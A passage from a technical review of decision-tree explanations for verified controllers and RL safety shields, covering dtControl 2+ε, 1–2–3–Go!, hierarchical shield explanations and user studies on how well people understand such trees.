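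Two details complicate the comparison. At ε = 0, dtControl 2+ε gave no result for ten benchmarks, because Storm's supposedly optimal controllers turned out to be slightly suboptimal. At least three of these benchmarks have tiny trees at 10⁻⁶, so part of the jump from 15 to 28 comes from benchmarks the tool couldn't handle at ε = 0. dtNESt mostly crashed when it was allowed some imprecision, so Kinská and colleagues ran it only at ε = 0. The comparison therefore sets its exact trees against approximate ones.

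Even so, 15 readable trees at ε = 0 is a large improvement on 2021, when none of the 19 Storm controllers had a tree that small. In the CSMA/CD protocol, for example, two stations share a channel, and the goal is to deliver their messages as quickly as possible. dtControl 2 needs 125 nodes and dtNESt needs 25, but dtControl 2+ε needs only five at ε = 10⁻⁶. In that tree, if station 1 is in its initial or transmitting phase, it finishes sending if there is no collision, and otherwise collision detection starts. If station 1 is waiting or done, station 2 goes ahead. At ε = 10⁻², the collision branch disappears and three nodes remain. This smaller tree is nearly optimal, but it doesn't show how the protocol handles collisions.

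### When one node is enough

The most extreme case is pnueli-zuck, a protocol in which five processes compete for a shared resource. Its exact tree has 171,373 nodes, and the new one has only one. That node selects the action that moves process 1 from its first waiting state to the next. In states where that action is unavailable, the controller chooses at random. Kinská and colleagues explain that the goal is reachable with probability 1 from every state, "making all scheduling and branching choices simultaneously optimal".

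That explanation goes too far, as their own two-state example shows. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues tested the same protocol in *1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2024). Choosing uniformly at random at every step reached the goal practically every time, but 1,000 controllers that each fixed an arbitrary action per state had an aggregate success rate of only 4%. In Kinská and colleagues' own results, only 4,096 of the 307,523 states have zero agency. So the choices do matter, and the single node works because the controller keeps randomising, which a reader could not learn from the tree.

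In other cases, the choices really don't matter. In the Israeli–Jalfon protocol, ten processes pass tokens around until only one token is left, which happens with probability 1 under any schedule. The tool deletes all 1,023 states, leaving nothing from which to learn a tree, whereas dtControl 2 built one with 1,317 nodes. It is useful to know that the schedule doesn't matter, but this doesn't explain why the protocol always succeeds. A model checker could also have established that any schedule works, without a tree, by computing that the minimum probability of success is 1.

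A one-node tree is also not enough to run a controller. The device needs a list of the actions available in each state and a source of random numbers. Kinská and colleagues consider it natural to assume that a system can pick any available action at random, but users can switch off the steps that rely on this assumption. dtPaynt also falls back on random actions. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the list usually exists elsewhere, for instance in a shield.

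### What the imprecision can cost

Because ε is measured from the initial state, a mistake counts in proportion to how likely the system is to reach the state where it occurs. If the system enters a state with probability 0.001, a tree with ε = 0.001 may do as badly as possible there, even if that means certain failure. These probabilities come from the model, so if real faults are more common than it assumes, the loss can be much greater than ε. The warehouse robot coped with its frequent faults because its controller had a sensible action for every state. Even at ε = 0, dtControl 2+ε drops states that its controller should never reach, so if someone pushed the hillside robot into the deleted column, it would take whatever action the nearest leaf contained. The tool accounts for such disturbances only if an engineer includes them in the model.

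For a safety goal, ε is the added risk of failure. Suppose the best controller fails once in 10,000 runs. With ε = 0.01, a tree may fail about 101 times in 10,000, roughly a hundred times as often. A cruise control would need a far smaller ε, or ε = 0.

An absolute ε can also hide the faults that the 2015 method was meant to explain. In the zeroconf model from that paper, the highest probability of an unresolved conflict is 0.009. At ε = 0.01, every tree therefore counts as good enough, including one that never causes a conflict. The pruning step in dtControl 2+ε returns a trivial tree whenever the best value is below ε. Brázdil and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the error relative to the best value.

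The safeguards in dtControl 2+ε nevertheless improve on the 2015 method. The user sets ε, a proof covers the deletion of states, and a model checker tests the finished tree. When Kinská and colleagues reimplemented the 2015 method, some of its trees missed the optimum by more than ε. But the safeguards ensure only that the tree meets the bound. Someone still has to decide whether that bound is acceptable for the system.

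### From small models to large ones

Azeem and colleagues, again including Křetínský, use trees to control systems that are too large for a model checker. Many large models are scaled-up versions of small ones, with more processes or longer time limits. The method, called 1–2–3–Go!, solves one or a few small versions exactly and learns a tree from their combined optimal decisions. The tree then controls versions of any size. This usually takes less than five seconds. A small tree is useful even if nobody reads it, because a simple rule is more likely to carry over to larger versions than a long list of special cases.

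The trees came close to the optimum in 13 of 21 cases, although in about half of those, choosing at random did just as well. One failure was in a CSMA network, where all the stations have to get their messages through without too many collisions. A tree learned from a small network never tests the variables of the added stations, so with five stations it succeeds with probability 0.05, compared with an optimum of 0.70. Another failure was in a Pac-Man model, where what the tree learned from surviving a few steps was little help in surviving longer. The tree also failed in the mutual-exclusion model, where changing a probability can change the best decisions, because it tests only state variables and its decisions stay the same.

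A tree is not guaranteed to be near-optimal on a larger model. However, evaluating one fixed controller is much easier than finding the best one, so an engineer can often compute or estimate how well the tree performs, even without knowing how much better another controller might be.

Researchers outside the group have also used such trees. Kinská and colleagues cite *Digging for Decision Trees* (Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns, 2024), a case study in sampling and learning strategies, as an example of trees that explain complex strategies. This is some evidence that the approach is useful to people who did not develop it, although Budde and Hartmanns work in the same field and co-wrote a report with Křetínský on a competition between verification tools.

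## Explaining what a learning agent may do, and whether people understand

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by having a program try out actions, collect rewards and gradually learn what works. It can handle much larger systems than a model checker can, but the resulting controller is usually a neural network that nobody can read, and trying out actions can be dangerous. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the network choose the actions, add a shield that blocks the risky ones, and use decision trees to explain the shield. Křetínský is a co-author, and his InOVationCS project helped fund the work, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025.

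A shield lists the actions the agent may take at each step. Engineers compute it from a model of the environment, usually as a large table. Because a shield is a permissive controller, which has to allow every action that is safe enough, an exact decision tree for it is often large too.

### Four classes of state

The method needs an MDP of the environment and a safety property, such as staying at least 20 metres from other cars. The risk of a state $s$ is the probability of violating the property within the next $h$ steps if the agent behaves as safely as possible:

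$$\mathrm{risk}(s,h) = \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{P}^{\pi}_{s}[\text{violation within } h \text{ steps}]$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all controllers. The risk of an action $a$ is the average risk of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s')\cdot \mathrm{risk}(s',h-1)$$

An action counts as safe if its risk is no higher than a threshold the user sets. In a safe state, every action is safe and the shield allows them all. In a critical state, only some actions are safe and the shield blocks the rest. In a dangerous state, nothing has gone wrong yet but every action's risk exceeds the threshold, so the shield allows only the least risky one. In an unsafe state, a violation has already happened and the shield allows nothing.

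This threshold limits the risk of each action separately, whereas the ε in dtControl 2+ε limits the total risk of a run. Suppose an agent at the edge of a hole can either walk away for good or stay, with a 7% chance of slipping in each time. Staying once has a risk of 7%, because the agent could still walk away afterwards, so a shield with a threshold of 7.5% allows it. But an agent that stays every time will almost certainly fall in eventually. A threshold of zero, which Rieder and colleagues use for their cars and aircraft, avoids this problem.

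### Three levels of explanation

In the paper's main example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and a person asks why the car is not allowed to keep its speed.

The level 1 tree sorts all states into the four classes. It shows that this state is critical because the distance to the obstacle, 4 metres, is between 3 and 10. The level 2 tree covers only the states in that leaf and shows which actions the shield allows there. Only braking is safe at less than 5 metres, while at a greater distance the car could also have kept its speed. The level 3 tree shows what would happen if the car took the forbidden action and kept its speed. It would then be at position 5, and even if it braked from there, it would hit the obstacle within two steps.

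To build a level 3 tree, the method assumes that the agent takes the forbidden action once and the safest available action from then on. It collects the most probable runs that end in a violation until their total probability exceeds the threshold. For example, in a simulated frozen lake with holes, the agent slips in a random direction with probability 0.05 and the threshold is 0.075. The level 3 tree for one forbidden step north contains runs that end in a hole, with a total probability of 0.08. The tree is a small counterexample for a single action, similar to those Křetínský and his co-authors simplified in 2015.

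Rieder and colleagues built the level 1 and level 2 trees with dtControl. The sizes are in table entries for the shield and in nodes for the trees:

| Model | Shield | Single tree | Level 1 | Level 2 (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, changeable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, changeable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
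| TaxiNet, one version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| TaxiNet, other version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

The hierarchy helps most on the three-lane highway with changeable speed. The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for this case, with just under 70 nodes at level 1 and an average of 36 at level 2. In TaxiNet, an aircraft must taxi close to the centreline, and the single tree is already fairly small. In one version, the level 1 tree and an average level 2 tree have 27 nodes together, compared with 39 in the single tree. In the other, they have 38 compared with 37, so the hierarchy saves nothing, and the same is true of the two highways with fixed speeds.

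The node counts also make the hierarchy look better than it is. To understand the whole shield, a person has to read a level 2 tree for every critical or dangerous leaf, and the table gives only the average size of those trees. One of them has 81 nodes on the two-lane highway with changeable speed. Understanding a single decision only requires following one path. If the trees for the largest highway are well balanced, that path has about eight tests in the single tree and about nine in the two smaller trees together. The hierarchy's real advantage is probably that a person can see how serious the situation is before going into the details.

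For the largest highway, computing a level 2 tree on a laptop took just under 3.6 seconds on average. Cars on this highway drive at 20 metres per second or more, so an explanation computed on request would come too late to affect what the car does. It could still help an engineer reviewing an incident, and she could compute the trees for all the leaves in advance.

### What a shield can't explain

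Other researchers have trained decision trees to imitate a neural network, which would explain its choices more directly. Rieder and colleagues instead kept the network to preserve its performance and its ability to handle large systems, and explained only the safety aspects to keep the trees compact.

The trees explain what the shield blocks, but not why the network chooses one allowed action over another. The shield allows every action in a safe state, so if the car changes lanes there for no apparent reason, the trees can't explain why. The network remains the kind of black box criticized in the InOVationCS objective. This may be acceptable for safety, because the shield limits the harm that a strange choice can do.

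This protection depends on the model being accurate about everything that affects safety. The model can leave out the rest, so it can be much smaller than the full environment. On the three-lane highway with changeable speed, the shielded agent still crashed a few times during training, which Rieder and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in their model.

The small trees also depend on predicates that people wrote by hand. One predicate computes how much distance beyond the 20-metre safety gap would remain if the car accelerated for one step. The level 1 tree for the largest highway is big because of special cases, such as a car that can still escape by moving to the rightmost lane and braking. Rieder and colleagues say that a predicate for these cases would shrink the tree drastically but require more detailed domain knowledge. They want to automate the search for predicates in future work.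 Tree size also depends on the layout of the environment. On random frozen lakes, the trees stayed small when holes covered about 4% of the grid and grew when holes covered 20%.

### Irrelevant tests on a path

Rieder and colleagues treat the tests on the path to a leaf as the explanation of a state's class. However, some of those tests can be irrelevant to the result, a problem that Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) analyse in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*. For example, suppose a heating controller should heat only if the temperature is at most 18 degrees and the window is closed. Its tree tests the temperature first, and tests the window only if the temperature is at most 18. When the room is that cold and the window is open, the path includes both tests, although the open window alone is enough to keep the heater off.

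When it's cold and the window is open, the path gives two reasons for "off": the temperature is at most 18, and the window is open. The temperature is irrelevant, because an open window always means "off". Testing the window first causes the same problem when it's warm and the window is closed. The path then includes the closed window, although the temperature alone means "off". Both trees have five nodes, the minimum for this controller, so even the smallest possible tree can give misleading reasons.

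*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) describes a quick repair. To check a test, a program removes it from the path and compares the remaining tests with every path that leads to a different result. If they contradict all of those paths, the removed test was redundant. In the example, only one path leads to "heat", and it requires a closed window. "The window is open" contradicts that path by itself, so the program can remove the temperature test. It has to keep the window test, because "at most 18" alone is compatible with heating.

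This check takes at most quadratic time in the size of the tree and doesn't change the tree itself, so it would be easy to add to dtControl. Some of dtControl's predicates share variables, so a simple version of the check might miss a redundant test, but it would never remove a necessary one.

### Do people understand small trees?

Rieder and colleagues call their explainable shields "compact and comprehensible", but they measured only compactness, using node count as their metric for explainability and leaving a user study to future work. Node count ignores the complexity of the predicates, which also matters, as Kinská and colleagues concede. According to *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), user studies support the common belief that ordinary decision trees are more interpretable than "oblique" ones, whose tests combine several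 variables. Many of dtControl's linear and algebraic predicates also combine several variables.

The most relevant experiment is in Tambwekar and Gombolay's *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (2024). They recruited 231 people online and showed them videos of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Participants answered four questions about what the car would do next, then answered them again with an explanation of its controller. Each person saw the explanation in one of four formats: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented text, or a program made of if-else statements. All four described the same controller, a complete tree of depth three with 15 nodes, which is Kinská and colleagues' limit for an explainable tree.

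The regression estimates suggest that people given the tree answered over one more question correctly, out of four, than people given either text. The program also did better than the simplified text on a score that combined improvement and confidence. The tree and the program compared more favourably with the texts among people with more computer science experience, which is encouraging if the intended readers are engineers. But participants rated the simplified text more useful than the tree.

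This is good evidence that a small tree helps people predict a controller, at least for a familiar task like driving. But a person wrote this controller, so its logic may have been more natural than a synthesised controller's. Nobody in the experiment saw a table or a BDD, the formats Křetínský and his co-authors want to replace. The program did fairly well, and dtControl can already export its trees in that form. A newer study in *ReShap* (2026) had 50 people infer a tree's actions in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, but it included no other format, so it can't show whether trees are better.

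People also need to notice when something is wrong. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) had 30 people direct a simulated car through a city with the help of a digital assistant. About 30% of the assistant's suggestions were wrong, and the explanations for these contained a telltale feature, such as a mention of the weather. The explanations were given as decision trees, sentences or highlighted images. Participants liked the trees least and took longest to read them, but they were less likely to make several mistakes in a row with them, which suggests that trees helped them work out what they had missed.

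These trees resemble the level 2 explanations of a shield because they justify one decision at a time. But the researchers wrote them by hand and planted the clues, so spotting a bad suggestion was much easier than finding a fault in a real model. In a second study by Silva and colleagues, with 60 people, participants accepted less bad advice when the assistant chose the format using both their preferences and their mistakes than when it used their preferences alone. So asking engineers which format they like is a poor way to find out which one helps them.

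The results are worse for validation, where a reader has to judge whether a formal description captures what people want. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this with signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on how a system behaves over time. They gave 62 people a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's robots. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plans that met it could lose, or no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases, with the specification shown as a formula, English text or a decision tree.

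Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three answers. The format made no significant difference. When a specification allowed the blue team to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. The researchers also reviewed 25 papers that described temporal logic as interpretable and found that none had tested this on people other than the authors.

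Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also called *STL*, tried to get people to think harder. They asked 55 people to judge ten specifications each, this time as either "valid" or "invalid". Two of the three groups had to draw example routes to support their answers, and one of them also received feedback on whether the routes met the specification. Both drawing groups spent about twice as long on the task as the control group, but their accuracy of 66% and 67% was not significantly better than the control group's 62%.

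Neither experiment tested a controller. A specification restricts whole plans, while a controller gives an action for each state, which is easier to look up. The trees in the 2023 study also had temporal requirements at their nodes instead of simple tests on the current state. The results are more worrying for shields and other permissive controllers, which also allow many different behaviours, so a reader looking for a fault has to think of the bad ones. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show people edge cases in which the system meets its requirements but violates their intentions. A level 3 tree does something similar for actions that the shield blocks. To find a fault in the model, an engineer would also need to see what could follow from the actions the shield allows.

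There is even less evidence that trees increase trust. Tambwekar and Gombolay found no significant effect of the format on trust, though all their participants had received some kind of explanation by the time they rated their trust. More trust isn't necessarily better, since Silva and colleagues warn that an explanation can lead people to accept bad advice without examining it. Expertise may not protect against this. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, the 13 people who were familiar with formal methods were highly confident in their answers, and about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.
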